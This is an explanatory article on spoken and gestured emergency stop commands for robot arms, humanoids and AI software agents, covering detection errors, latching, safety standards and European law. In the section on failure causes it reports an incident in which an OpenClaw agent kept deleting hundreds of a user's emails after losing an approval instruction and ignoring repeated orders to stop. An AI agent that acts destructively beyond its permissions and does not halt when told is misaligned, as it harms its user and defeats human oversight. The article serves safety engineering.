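# Voice and Gesture Emergency Stop Commands for AI Systems: Usability, Errors and Spoofing

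## What a spoken or gestured stop command is

A spoken or gestured stop command is a word, phrase or bodily signal that a system treats as an order to halt. These systems include industrial robot arms, assistive arms for disabled people, humanoid robots, drones and driverless vehicles. They also include voice assistants and software agents (programs in which an AI model carries out tasks such as sorting a mailbox), where the command stops an activity rather than a motion. Many of these systems also have a stop button or an off switch, and the voice or gesture command is for moments when nobody can reach it.

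Suppose that a person in a wheelchair has asked the robot arm beside them for a drink. The arm brings the cup in too low and too close, and the person can neither push it away nor reach a button. They say "stop". Xiao and Cossovich (2026), in *VoiceGuard*, built a prototype for people in this position. The spoken word is the first of five links between the danger and an arm that is safely at rest:

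1. The person acts, by saying the word or making the sign. This link fails if they notice the danger too late, cannot get the word out, or use a wording that the system does not know.
2. A sensor, usually a microphone or a camera, picks up the act. Noise can drown the voice, and a body or a piece of furniture can hide the hand.
3. A detector, which is a program that examines the sound or the image, decides whether it contained the stop command. It can pass over a real command or find one where there was none.
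4. A controller halts the system. The order can reach it late, or reach it in time and still leave the machine moving.
5. The system stays halted until a person resets it. This link fails if the system starts up again by itself or on a stray word.

Engineers usually use a shorter chain. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, divides the equipment into input, processing and output elements. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses much the same split (detection, evaluation, reaction) for a work cell at Siemens where a humanoid robot picks up and places a small cube. Both schemes begin at the device, which makes sense for a button because a press is hardly ever ambiguous. The chain for a spoken or gestured stop needs separate links for the person and the sensor, because a shout or a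 raised hand is often ambiguous.

The person who stops a robot may not be the person in danger. *Somatic Safety* (2025) includes a transcript from a dance workshop where a dancer, prostheses off, lay back on cushions near a moving robot arm while an operator watched it with her hand over a red button. The arm changed direction towards the dancer's legs. About two seconds later, its tip came close to the dancer's thigh and the operator pressed the button. The dancer had already drawn both arms in, perhaps to fend the robot off. With a spoken command, the dancer could also have tried to stop the robot, but this would have worked only if the microphone picked up the command and the detector recognised it.

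Engineers call the fifth link latching. Under the ISO standard, an emergency stop holds until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not itself restart the machine. In the Siemens cell, the operator has to remove the cause of the stop and then acknowledge it on a control panel. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025) describes a robot arm that halts when the user says "STOP" and stays halted until the user says "OKAY". The system recognized both words in every trial with three participants. But "okay" is one of the most common words in conversation, and the trials tested only deliberate commands, so they don't show how often a chance "okay" would release the arm.

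### Emergency stops and other ways of halting

An emergency stop, or E-stop, is a function that lets a person halt a machine with a single action to avert or reduce a danger. The dangers covered by the ISO standard include harm to people and damage to the machine or to the work in progress. Under the standard, designers should make sure that nobody has to think through the consequences before using the stop. For example, a person in a wheelchair should be able to say the stop word before considering whether stopping will spill a drink.

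A pause command does not imply danger. The user wants the task to wait and then continue, perhaps because a caregiver has come in to talk. Pause and stop commands differ in what the user expects to happen next, though the machine may respond to both in the same way. In Xiao and Cossovich's prototype, for example, the words "stop" and "pause" both halt the arm.

A normal stop ends work under ordinary conditions, such as at the end of a shift. *Stop and Emergency Stop Function*, a technical note from the motor-drive maker Kollmorgen, describes it as the way to shut a machine down in normal operation. It is more routine than an emergency stop but still matters for safety. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, the 2025 standards for industrial robots require a safety function for it.

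A sensor typically triggers a protective stop. In the Siemens cell, a light curtain, a row of beams across the open side, halts the humanoid when a person breaks the beams. A draft of the industrial robot standard from ISO (2020) defines a protective stop as an interruption that ends motion for safeguarding and keeps the program's place so that work can resume. Ding and colleagues treat the light curtain as the main protection and the emergency button as a supplement, since the curtain works even when nobody has noticed the danger. The kinds of stop differ more in what triggers them and why than in what the machine then does. In this cell, the curtain and the button produce the same halt and need the same manual reset.

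ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current standard for industrial robot cells, covers emergency, protective and normal stops under separate headings. Researchers use the terms more loosely. The makers of the arm that answers to "STOP" and "OKAY" call their spoken command an emergency stop. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), an analysis of a robot that helps position patients for breast imaging, treats a patient's spoken request as a request for a protective stop. The name a research paper gives a stop command is therefore a poor guide to how dependable the command is.

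Shutting down a software agent is different again, because the agent may be able to act on the world in several ways. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* divides an agent into an AI model and a harness, the ordinary software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling the model to stop achieves little if the harness still lets it use the tools. The article recommends a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access to its systems and are doing nothing further. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* uses "kill switch" for any mechanism that shuts an agent down before it does more damage, and notes that halting an AI model can disrupt critical services that rely on it.

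Some agents have a stop command in the narrow sense. OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat messages, keeps a list of phrases that abort a running task, including "stop", "please stop" and "do not do that". The phrase must be the whole message, so a longer sentence containing "stop" does not trigger the command, even if a human reader would clearly understand it as a request to stop.

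### Stop categories

None of these names specifies how a machine comes to rest. Engineers describe this with stop categories, which come from an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines and differ mainly in what happens to the power. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues, 2022) describes the categories and how three commercial robot arms implement them. The last column of the table gives the paper's findings for one of the arms, the UR10e, which is designed to work alongside people.

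| Category | What happens | Everyday comparison | On the UR10e arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off at once. Each joint brakes as fast as it can, and the arm may leave its planned path. | Someone pulls the plug of a running fan. | Only when the arm exceeds a safety limit or detects a fault |
| 1 | The arm brakes under power. Power goes off once it stands still. | A driver brakes to a halt and then switches off the engine. | The emergency stop, in a variant that keeps to the planned path |
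| 2 | The arm brakes under power and power stays on, while a safety system checks that the arm holds its position. | A driver waits at a red light with the engine running. | The "safeguard stop", which an outside sensor can trigger |

So the emergency stop on this arm does not cut the power first. The stop category also matters to anyone the arm has already touched. Svarny and colleagues found in 2,250 collision measurements that it had important effects on the forces involved.

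Category 0 is usually a safe default for a fixed arm, but it is hazardous for a walking humanoid, which falls over without power. Ding and colleagues therefore make their robot stop and stand, using power to keep its balance. They tentatively compare this to category 1, but leave the final classification open until someone verifies how the robot stops internally. It looks closer to category 2 for as long as the power stays on. The 2020 draft standard defines a safe state as the condition in which safety is achieved, and recognizes that in some situations this state lasts only while something keeps controlling the machine. A drone in the air is another example.

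### Errors and delay

A detector scores each stretch of sound or video for how closely it resembles the stop command, and reports a command when the score exceeds the detection threshold. A false alarm is a halt when nobody gave the command, such as when a caregiver says "the bus stop has moved" and the arm halts. A miss is a command that goes undetected, such as when the user says "stop" and the arm keeps moving. Lowering the threshold makes misses rarer and false alarms more frequent, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both at once requires a better detector, a clearer signal or a more distinctive command.

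Misses are usually worse than false alarms, but false alarms also cause problems. The mammography analysis rates an unrecognised stop request "High" and a robot that will not move when it should "Medium". An active emergency stop is one possible cause of the second failure, which leaves the patient in an uncomfortable, half-finished position. If an arm halts several times an hour for no reason, its user may also switch the detector off, and every later command will then be missed.

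Stopping delay is the time from a stated starting point until the system is at rest. For example, a user might need one second to notice a danger and say the stop word, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second might need another 0.2 seconds to come to rest. Counted from the end of the word, the delay is 0.2 seconds and the arm travels 5 centimetres. Counted from the first sign of danger, the delay is 1.2 seconds and the arm travels 30 centimetres. The second delay is the one that matters to the person in front of the arm. Xiao and Cossovich measure from the end of the word, which is a reasonable way to test a machine but leaves out the human part of the delay.

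### Three causes of failure

"Miss" refers to an outcome, whatever its cause. People often confuse three causes because in each case the person who gave the command sees the machine keep going.

Misrecognition is an unintended error, such as when the detector misses a spoken "stop" over the noise of a vacuum cleaner. In an attack on recognition, someone deliberately forges a command, so that the system accepts an order no authorised person gave, or blocks a genuine command, so that it never registers. A detector that performs very well in everyday noise may still do badly against a person trying to fool it, and error rates from ordinary use do not measure how well it resists such attacks.

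In the remaining case, the system recognises the command and does not halt. *CoEvolve* (2026) reports an example in which two humanoid robots were moving a shared load. The test called for a move of 25 centimetres, and a program, rather than a spoken command, triggered the stop after about 19. The order to idle went out to both robots within a millisecond, and they took it up within roughly 14 milliseconds more. Both then travelled almost another half a metre. This is a single recorded run, and it does not identify the cause of the extra motion. It still shows that a machine can stop far too late even when the command is detected quickly and correctly, and better speech recognition would not have helped.

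The mammography analysis treats an unrecognised stop request as one hazard, which could result from failed speech recognition, an input missed by the interface, an unavailable manual control or a software error. It recommends separate channels for voice, screen and manual control, with at least one safety-rated path that does not depend on the user interface. This is sensible when nobody can predict which part will fail.

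The cause of a failed stop command can be difficult to identify afterwards. In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent began deleting the emails of Summer Yue, the director of AI alignment at Meta. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost an earlier instruction to seek approval when its software condensed the conversation to save space. That explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after Yue had repeatedly told the agent to stop. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of messages were lost. A test version of the software from OpenClaw (2026), numbered for the day after the incident's listed date, added "stop openclaw", "please stop" and "do not do that" to the list of stop phrases and began to accept exclamation marks after them. The timing suggests misrecognition. The detector may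 have treated Yue's orders as ordinary chat, although any person would have understood them. But this evidence is circumstantial, and an agent that had registered the order and carried on would have looked the same to an observer. Yue ended the episode by going to the host computer and terminating the agent there, which did not depend on the detector.

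## Whether a voice or gesture can count as an emergency stop

Researchers can call a spoken command an emergency stop, but a manufacturer selling a robot arm that obeys one must satisfy safety standards and, in Europe, machinery law. Both allow a word or gesture to trigger an emergency stop, but not to replace the device that a person presses, pulls or steps on. Some of the reasons are formal, and others concern things that a microphone or camera does worse than a button.

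### The ISO 13850 requirements

ISO 13850, the emergency-stop standard, applies to nearly all machines but exempts hand-held ones and those on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Software agents are not machines in this sense, so the standard is at most a model for them. The table compares spoken and gestured commands with five of the standard's requirements. The verdicts follow from the standard's wording and are not official.

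| Requirement | Spoken command | Gesture |
|---|---|---|
| A single human action | Meets it, if one word or phrase is enough | Meets it, if one pose is enough |
| Available at all times and in every operating mode | Might meet it in a quiet place, with a detector that needs no network | Usually fails, because a camera has to see the person |
| A manually actuated device | Fails | Fails |
| Stays stopped until a manual reset | Might meet it, if the word trips a device that latches | Might meet it, on the same condition |
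| No need to weigh the consequences first | Might meet it, depending on what the halt does | Might meet it, depending on what the halt does |

The single-action requirement is easy to meet. "Robot, stop" counts as one action if the detector accepts it as one continuous phrase. But some voice assistants wait for a wake word (the name that makes them start listening) and respond to it before they accept an order, so the user has to perform two actions. It is doubtful whether a gesture counts as a single action if it combines two poses, or if the user has to hold a pose until the camera confirms it.

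Availability is a harder requirement to meet, because an emergency stop has to override every other function, whatever the machine is doing. A voice detector therefore has to keep listening while the robot is talking, while other software restarts and while the internet connection is down, and noise can still mask the command. A camera needs light and a clear view, and the person who most needs the stop may be behind the arm or pinned under it.

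Touchscreens are a precedent for voice and gesture stops. In *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), a collection of engineers' answers in the trade magazine Control Design, three specialists from the sensor maker Sick write that a touchscreen may not serve as an emergency stop device. One reason is that it stops working if it loses power or somebody reprograms it. The other is that an electrical standard requires "direct opening action", meaning that the movement of the button itself forces the electrical contacts apart, without relying on a spring. Both objections also apply to a speech detector. Rebecca Stephenson of the engineering firm Gray Solutions is less strict in the same article. She thinks touchscreen stops may be technically feasible, and would look at failure rates, false activations and how quickly operators can reach the stop. Her criteria are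 more informative about safety, but a certifier is likely to give the Sick specialists' answer.

Wireless emergency stops show how a less direct channel can become acceptable. According to the Sick specialists, the system has to monitor its own radio link, warn the operator when the signal weakens, and stop the machine if the link stays down too long. A voice channel could similarly halt the arm when its microphone fails or the room becomes too loud, though an arm that stopped whenever someone turned on a blender would be hard to use. The channel also could not check in advance that it will understand a frightened person.

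Neither voice nor gesture satisfies the requirement for a manually actuated device. A gesture may use the hand, but it does not push or pull on anything. A manually actuated device does not strictly have to be operated by hand. Control Design's contributors list pull ropes, foot pedals, and bars pushed with the body among the acceptable devices, all of which have a part that moves when someone acts on it.

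Control software can latch a halt after a spoken command as well as after a button press, but the reset is difficult. Under the standard, a person resets the stop by disengaging the device, for example by twisting the button until it pops out, and a spoken word leaves nothing to disengage. A designer can get around this by having the detector trip a relay that someone must reset at a panel. Releasing the arm with a second word, as in the "OKAY" prototype, almost certainly does not qualify.

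Whether users have to weigh the consequences of an emergency stop depends more on what happens when the machine stops than on how they give the command. If stopping makes a humanoid robot fall over, the user has to think first, even with a button. Speech adds another problem when one word has several meanings. If "stop" can end the music, interrupt the robot's talking or freeze the arm, depending on what the system was doing, a user may hesitate, unsure which will happen. A safe phrase with only one meaning avoids this, but people have to remember it.

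A standard for a particular kind of machine takes precedence over ISO 13850 where the two differ, so a robot standard could allow spoken emergency stops. ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard revised in 2025, does not appear to do so, although a spoken command could in principle trigger any of the kinds of stop it covers. In the Siemens cell, people also press a button to stop the humanoid robot in an emergency.

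### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, makes similar requirements binding. Section 1.2.4.3 of its Annex III requires most machines to have at least one emergency stop device, with controls that people can identify, see and reach quickly. People cannot see a spoken command, and although a sign could tell them the phrase, a visitor who has not read the sign cannot use it. Designers of buttons try to spare people any reading. According to Control Design's contributors, the button is red, the background is yellow where practicable, and neither normally carries text, because people might lose time working out what the text means.

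For people who can speak, a voice command gives quick access to the stop from more places than a button does.

The same section requires emergency stop devices to back up other safeguards, not replace them, as does ISO 13850. The American standard ANSI B11.19, which the Sick specialists quote, explains that somebody has to notice the danger and then act, so the device neither detects a hazard nor keeps anyone away from it. This applies to both buttons and spoken commands. An assistive arm is badly designed if it is safe only when its user shouts in time, no matter how good its speech recognition is.

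Section 1.1.6(g) mentions words and gestures, but it does not make a spoken stop an emergency stop device. It covers machines whose behaviour can evolve and that work with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, makers must adapt these machines to respond to people "adequately and appropriately", with words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement given as examples in brackets. It is unclear whether the examples describe the person's signals or the machine's replies. On either reading, the provision belongs to a list of ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. A maker could still cite it as a reason to add a spoken stop.

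Section 1.2.1(a) requires control systems, where the circumstances and risks call for it, to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties to create a hazardous situation. This is harder to achieve with a voice channel than with an ordinary button. A person normally has to stand next to a button to misuse it, but a voice channel takes in sound from anyone within earshot and from any loudspeaker, so its designers have more attempts to foresee. The provision applies more clearly to a forged release command, or to noise that hides a genuine command, than to a forged "stop", which will often leave the machine in a safe state.

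If a speech detector runs on a distant server, losing the network connection also disables the spoken stop, possibly without the knowledge of people who depend on it. Under section 1.2.6, the loss of a network connection must not lead to a hazardous situation. A local stop path avoids this problem.

Using machine learning may also require a stricter approval procedure. An outside body must assess safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a law firm's guide, interprets this as covering any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions, but the quoted wording is narrower. A keyword spotter that its maker trains once and then freezes does not obviously evolve, so the rule may not cover it.

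### When the European rules apply

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The text as first published gave 14 January, a miscalculation that the EU corrected within a week, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

Industry has since asked for a partial delay. CECIMO's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026), a joint industry position, warned that people may interpret some of the new requirements differently. According to IBF Solutions, industry representatives wanted to delay section 1.1.9, on protection against corruption of software and data, and section 1.2.1(f), on keeping logs, until 11 December 2027. They did not ask to delay the provision on malicious attempts. The amendments adopted by late July 2026 contain no such delay. The Department for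 the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026), written in August for Northern Ireland, where the regulation also applies, still gives 20 January 2027 as the application date.

The EU's AI Act refers more directly to stopping. Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people who oversee an AI system classed as high-risk must, as appropriate and proportionate, be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A "similar procedure" could include a spoken command, or a typed one to a software agent. Article 14 does not require a visible device or latching, but it covers only the people assigned to oversee the system. In the dance workshop, that would have been the operator with her hand over the button, not the dancer on the cushions.

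Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems on the AI Act's list of sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The omnibus also removed machinery from this part of the Act. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. A robot arm with a speech detector will therefore not come under Article 14 directly, but similar requirements should apply to it through machinery law. Medical devices stay under the AI Act, which could matter for a robot that positions patients for breast imaging.

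Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* objects that this leaves AI safety components in machines without AI-specific rules for two years. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that works on occupational risks, notes that the general safety requirements still apply in full. Both points are correct. The gap matters in practice for a spoken stop, because the general requirements rule out a control system whose faults cause danger but do not specify how many voices a maker should test.

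A maker's description of the command matters too. The omnibus defines a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A maker could avoid the first test by selling the spoken stop as a convenience, but the second is harder to avoid once users rely on the command. In a memorandum reproduced by the Department for the Economy, UK officials say they expect few machines to meet the high-risk test for now.

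### Performance levels and missed commands

A speech module may come with a safety rating that seems to show people can depend on it. Under ISO 13849-1, engineers rate the control circuit behind a safety function with a performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest), and each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. Level c, the minimum for a new emergency stop circuit according to the Sick specialists in Control Design, corresponds to one to three dangerous failures per million hours. Even the upper end is one failure in about 38 years of continuous running.

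A dangerous failure in this sense is typically a fault, such as a relay that has stuck and no longer cuts the power. A recogniser that misses a shout usually has no fault. Its microphone, processor and wiring all work, but the program scores the shout just below the detection threshold. The failure rate used to determine the performance level doesn't include these misses, so the electronics of a speech module could meet level d even if the module missed one command in fifty.

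Converting misses into failures per hour does not help, because the result depends on how often the user needs the stop. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a recogniser misses 2% of stop commands. If its user needs the stop once a month, or every 730 hours, the expected rate is 0.02 ÷ 730, or about 27 missed commands per million hours, which is in the range for level a. If the user needs the stop once in five years, or every 43,800 hours, the rate is about 0.5 per million hours, which is in the range for level d. The recogniser is no better in the second case, and each stop command still has a one in fifty chance of being missed.

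Routine tests also find faults more easily than misses. Pressing a stop button every week will reveal a broken contact. Saying "stop" every week in a calm voice and a quiet room will show that the microphone works, but will reveal little about how well the recogniser handles a scream. Users can't rely on a second try either, because a hoarse voice or loud fan that causes one miss will probably cause another. Two misses in a row are therefore likely to happen more often than the once in 2,500 attempts expected if misses were independent. Car engineers have a separate standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when a sensor works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Buyers of a spoken stop likewise need both a performance level for the circuit and a miss rate per command for the recogniser, measured with the kinds of people and noise present where it will be used.

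### Replacing the button or adding to it

The case for voice is that a button does not protect everyone. The wheelchair user in Xiao and Cossovich's example cannot reach one, and a worker whose hands are trapped may see one but be unable to press it. A button that passes inspection may still not help either of them. The European Union's Machinery Regulation gives this argument some support, because its ergonomic principles include adapting controls to the foreseeable characteristics of operators and avoiding movements or forces beyond their capacity. A button is also hardly "quickly accessible" to someone who cannot lift an arm.

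One reply is that a designer should look for another movement before turning to speech. The standards already allow pedals and bars that people push with the body, so a bar beside the headrest might suit someone who can turn their head. Noise does not affect a bar, which is also much closer than a microphone to what the standards describe. But some people who can speak have no movement they can rely on in an emergency.

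Another reply is that a spoken stop should add to the button, not replace it. In Control Design's article, Luiz Shida of the controls maker IDEC makes this point about remote controls and touch panels. He writes that they should not replace a required emergency stop device, but that a remote function could serve as a supplementary way to trigger it. He notes that ISO 13850 provides for the operator or another person to operate the device but does not specify whether they must do so directly. A speech detector would work well as such a supplementary trigger. The spoken word would trip the same latching device as the button, and a person would reset it there.

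The wiring has to let the voice command and the button each stop the machine, without either blocking the other. If the system misses a spoken command, the button still works as before. Adding voice control makes false alarms more frequent, but they trigger a stop that the designers already had to make safe. The larger risk is that an owner who trusts the voice command may mount the button further away or let the arm move faster. A missed command then does more harm than the same emergency would have done without voice control.

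The case for adding a voice or gesture stop to the button, rather than replacing the button, is strong where a caregiver or co-worker is usually nearby, because that person can press the button when the recogniser fails. It is weaker for someone who lives alone with an assistive arm. The spoken command is then the only stop the user has, and the maker could excuse a mediocre detector by calling it a supplement. Keeping the button does this user no harm, and a visitor may need it. But the maker should test the spoken command as if there were no button, and limit the arm's speed and force so that an unheard "stop" leads to a spilled drink rather than an injury.

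## How a system detects a spoken stop command

A system can detect a spoken stop command in three main ways. A keyword spotter compares the sound with a few fixed words. A transcription program turns all speech into text, and a second program searches the text for "stop". A large language model can process the audio and infer what the speaker wants. For an emergency stop, the keyword spotter is usually the best choice, because it is quick and small enough to run on the robot itself. The other two recognize more wordings, so they are useful as a backup.

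### Inside a keyword spotter

The microphone measures sound pressure, typically 16,000 times a second, and the software cuts the measurements into short frames. openWakeWord, the open-source detector in Xiao and Cossovich's wheelchair-mounted arm, processes 80 milliseconds of audio at a time, so it can reassess the sound about 12 times a second.

The software then calculates how much energy the sound has at different pitches. *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting* (López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues, 2021) found that designers divide the pitches into 20 to 128 bands. The bands are narrow at low pitches and wide at high ones, roughly as in human hearing. Placed side by side, the frames form a picture of the sound, with time along one edge and pitch along the other. In this picture, "stop" appears as a high-pitched hiss, a short gap, a vowel and an abrupt end.

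A small neural network, trained on labelled recordings, processes roughly the last second of the picture and gives a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to contain the stop word. Many networks also score "other speech" and "background noise", and the scores add up to 1.

The stretches of sound that the network examines should overlap. López-Espejo and colleagues point out that without overlap, a word can be split between two stretches and score too low in both, so the detector misses it. With overlap, the detector may register one word twice, so designers of voice assistants often block it for a moment after each detection. A stop detector is better off without this block, because a second halt has no effect on an arm that is already still, while a block that outlasts the reset could make the detector miss a new command.

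Single scores are erratic, so the software usually averages the last few before comparing them with the detection threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and someone says "stop", producing scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.9. The average of the latest three is 0.33 at the third score and 0.6 at the fourth, so the detector reports the word at the fourth. A slammed door that produces 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1 never averages more than 0.37, so the arm keeps moving. In this example, averaging delays detection of the real command by one step. If each step lasts 80 milliseconds, an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second travels another 2 centimetres in that time.

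Other designers require several high scores instead of a high average. The household robot in *A Mobile Manipulation System for One-Shot Teaching of Complex Tasks in Homes* (2019) accepts a word only after three scores of at least 0.5. In its makers' test on 1.8 hours of speech, Earshot, a detector for the phrase "Hey Earshot", gave about four false alarms when one score above 0.5 was enough. When it needed more than one, it gave none and still caught 98.4% of the genuine phrases. This was a short test of a single phrase, but it suggests that waiting briefly for another high score can prevent false alarms.

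Waiting for more sound improves accuracy. *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Garai and Samui, 2025) describes a two-stage design in which the system decides most cases from an early score and the doubtful ones from a later score based on more audio. A robot arm could slow down on the early score and latch the halt on the later one.

Published miss rates can hide this kind of delay. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) counts a phrase as detected if the detector responds within half a second of its end. That is reasonable for waking a voice assistant, but a robot arm moving at 25 centimetres a second could travel another 12 centimetres before it began to brake.

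### Transcription and language models

With transcription, a designer can add a new stop word just by adding it to a list. But the program often waits for the end of a sentence before it transcribes anything. *WeHelp* (2024) describes a robot for wheelchair users that collects sound until it has a complete stretch of speech, transcribes it, and searches the text for keywords that call in a remote human assistant. While it transcribes, it ignores any new sound. A user who has to repeat a call for the assistant loses a few seconds, but the same design would be dangerous for a stop command. If a user said "bring me the cup" and then "stop" a moment later, the robot might never transcribe the "stop".

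Transcription errors can also create or remove commands. Kolb and Schiffner (2023), in *Evaluation of approaches for the recognition of semantically similar voice-commands*, tested an older transcription program, DeepSpeech, for steering a vehicle on the Moon or Mars. They collected 1,215 recordings from 49 people, mostly of phrases chosen to be confusing. The program transcribed only 31% exactly and turned "write" into "right", which would have registered as a command to turn. "Stop" was among the words it transcribed best. Its confidence scores were slightly higher for wrong transcriptions than for correct ones, so a confidence threshold would not have removed the errors.

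Transcription programs are much better now. Kim and colleagues measured a word error rate of 2.8% for one recent program on recordings of people reading aloud. But even a perfect transcript doesn't show whether a word is meant as a command. Kolb and Schiffner's examples include "We left the base" and "You are right", where "left" and "right" aren't commands. Similarly, a system that only searched for the word "stop" would halt an arm when someone said "don't stop".

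A language model can handle such sentences, and also orders that no designer listed, such as "that's close enough", but it might misjudge a genuine order. Xiao and Cossovich use a language model for ordinary requests, and it is supposed to ignore remarks addressed to a caregiver. If stop commands also went through the model, it could misclassify a shouted "stop" as such a remark and leave the arm moving.

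Voice assistants often combine a local keyword spotter with a second check on a distant server. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, this check greatly reduces false alarms in Google's assistant but slightly increases misses. It also adds delay. Microsoft's *What is keyword recognition?* describes a server that searches up to two seconds of audio before it rejects a phrase. An emergency stop should not wait for this check, so the local detector should halt the arm by itself. A language model could run alongside it and trigger a stop on unusual wordings, but should never be able to block a stop.

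### Two robot arms that obey "stop"

Xiao and Cossovich's prototype, VoiceGuard, follows this division of labour. When the user says "Hey Rudi", it starts streaming audio to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a Google language model. The model turns the request into a short form that names, for example, the cup as the object and the user's mouth as the destination. A rule-based program checks the form. The arm is then moved by a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which turns camera images and an instruction in words directly into robot movements.

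The stop detector runs continuously on a laptop, needs no wake phrase, and sends its order directly to the program that controls the joints. It therefore still works when the internet connection fails or the language model stalls, but a laptop crash would disable it.

Xiao and Cossovich tested the detector 20 times by having lab members say "stop" while the arm approached its target. The arm halted every time. The median time from the end of the word to the last joint movement was 210 milliseconds.

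The median halt time is encouraging, and it includes braking, which many speech tests leave out. The 20 successes are weaker evidence of reliability, because a detector that misses one command in ten would still pass a test of this length about 12% of the time. Xiao and Cossovich don't report the slowest halt or how often the detector halted the arm by mistake. The test took place at a fixed tray with people who knew the system, and a study with wheelchair users was still under ethics review.

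They tested the language model separately on 60 utterances. The first author said ten versions of each of four requests, plus 20 utterances that were ambiguous or not meant for the arm. The system responded correctly to 55. A language model would probably do better on "stop", which is simpler than most of these requests, but five errors in 60 are a good reason to keep the model out of the stop path.

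*Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (December 2025) describes a robot arm that halts on "STOP" and moves again on "OKAY". The system sends microphone audio to AssemblyAI, a commercial transcription service, and repeatedly checks for the resulting text. An ordinary instruction takes effect only if it ends with "execute", but "STOP" needs no such ending and skips the language model that plans the arm's movements. Skipping the model is essential because the arm needs about seven seconds for each step planned with it.

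The arm took 1.41 seconds on average to respond to a spoken stop, long enough to travel 35 centimetres at 25 centimetres a second. For an arm that brings a cup to someone's face, that delay is too long to support the paper's claim that a robot run by a language model need not compromise on safety. The recognition test is also much smaller than it looks. Its high scores for 30 commands count correctly transcribed words, and each of the three participants apparently said "stop" only once.

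The two delays are not strictly comparable, because the paper on the "OKAY" arm does not specify when timing began. But the difference is large, and transcription through an outside service probably accounts for much of it.

| | Keyword spotter | Transcription and search | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured stopping delay | 0.21 seconds (median, VoiceGuard) | 1.41 seconds (mean, "OKAY" arm) | Neither prototype sends stop commands this way |
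| Network | Not needed | Needed if the transcription runs on a server | Needed in VoiceGuard |
| Wordings it accepts | The few it was trained on | Any on a list | Almost any |
| Typical miss | The word scores just below the threshold | The program waits for the sentence to end, or writes down another word | The model decides that the order was meant for someone else |
| Typical false alarm | A similar sound, or the word in conversation | The word in conversation | The model takes a remark for an order |

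### Choosing the phrase

"Stop" is probably the word most English speakers would say without thinking, but it is a poor word for a detector. Picovoice, a company that sells keyword spotters, advises against phrases with fewer than six phonemes (the separate sounds in a word), because they are harder to detect and cause more false alarms. "Stop" has four, and "okay", which releases the other arm, has three. Microsoft's *Recommendations and guidelines for keyword recognition* suggests four to seven syllables and warns against words that people often say in conversation, such as "go".

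Kim and colleagues' results fit this advice. Their detectors, built from the inner layers of transcription programs, missed 12% to 19% of single short words on average, but one missed only 4.5% of recordings of the phrase "Hey Snips". The length of the phrase may explain only part of the gap, because the two tests used different recordings and different measures of false alarms.

The variety of sounds in a phrase matters as well as its length. Picovoice recommends phrases that combine many different sounds, because fewer everyday words resemble them. Earshot's makers trained their detector to reject words and phrases such as "gunshot" and "worth a shot", which end like their phrase. A detector for "stop" needs similar training to reject "top", "shop" and "stopped". This training does not help with "the bus stop has moved", which contains the word "stop" itself.

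A safe phrase such as "emergency halt" avoids most of these problems, but people have to remember it and it takes longer to say. "Emergency halt" might take one second, and "stop" less than half a second. Microsoft's guidelines allow up to two seconds, in which time an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel half a metre. Advice on wake words ignores this delay because it doesn't injure anyone when the device is a smart speaker.

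A home robot should therefore accept both "stop" and a safe phrase. "Stop" works for users who react by instinct and visitors who have never heard of a safe phrase, while the safe phrase gives regular users a command that is easier to detect. Running both takes little extra computing power. openWakeWord's developers say one core of a Raspberry Pi 3, a cheap hobbyist computer, can run 15 to 20 phrase detectors at once. However, each extra phrase adds false alarms.

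Some designers use silence to tell a command from a mention of the command word. In the forum thread *Wake word add silence requirement*, greg_dickson complained that saying "my wake word is ok google" wakes the assistant. The reply recommends accepting the wake word only if there is background noise without speech before and after it. Microsoft's detector similarly relies on a short silence before the keyword and does not support keywords in the middle of a sentence. Requiring silence is a bad rule for emergencies because someone who shouts "no, no, stop!" or "stop, stop, stop" leaves no silence between the words. Waiting for silence afterwards would also delay the halt.

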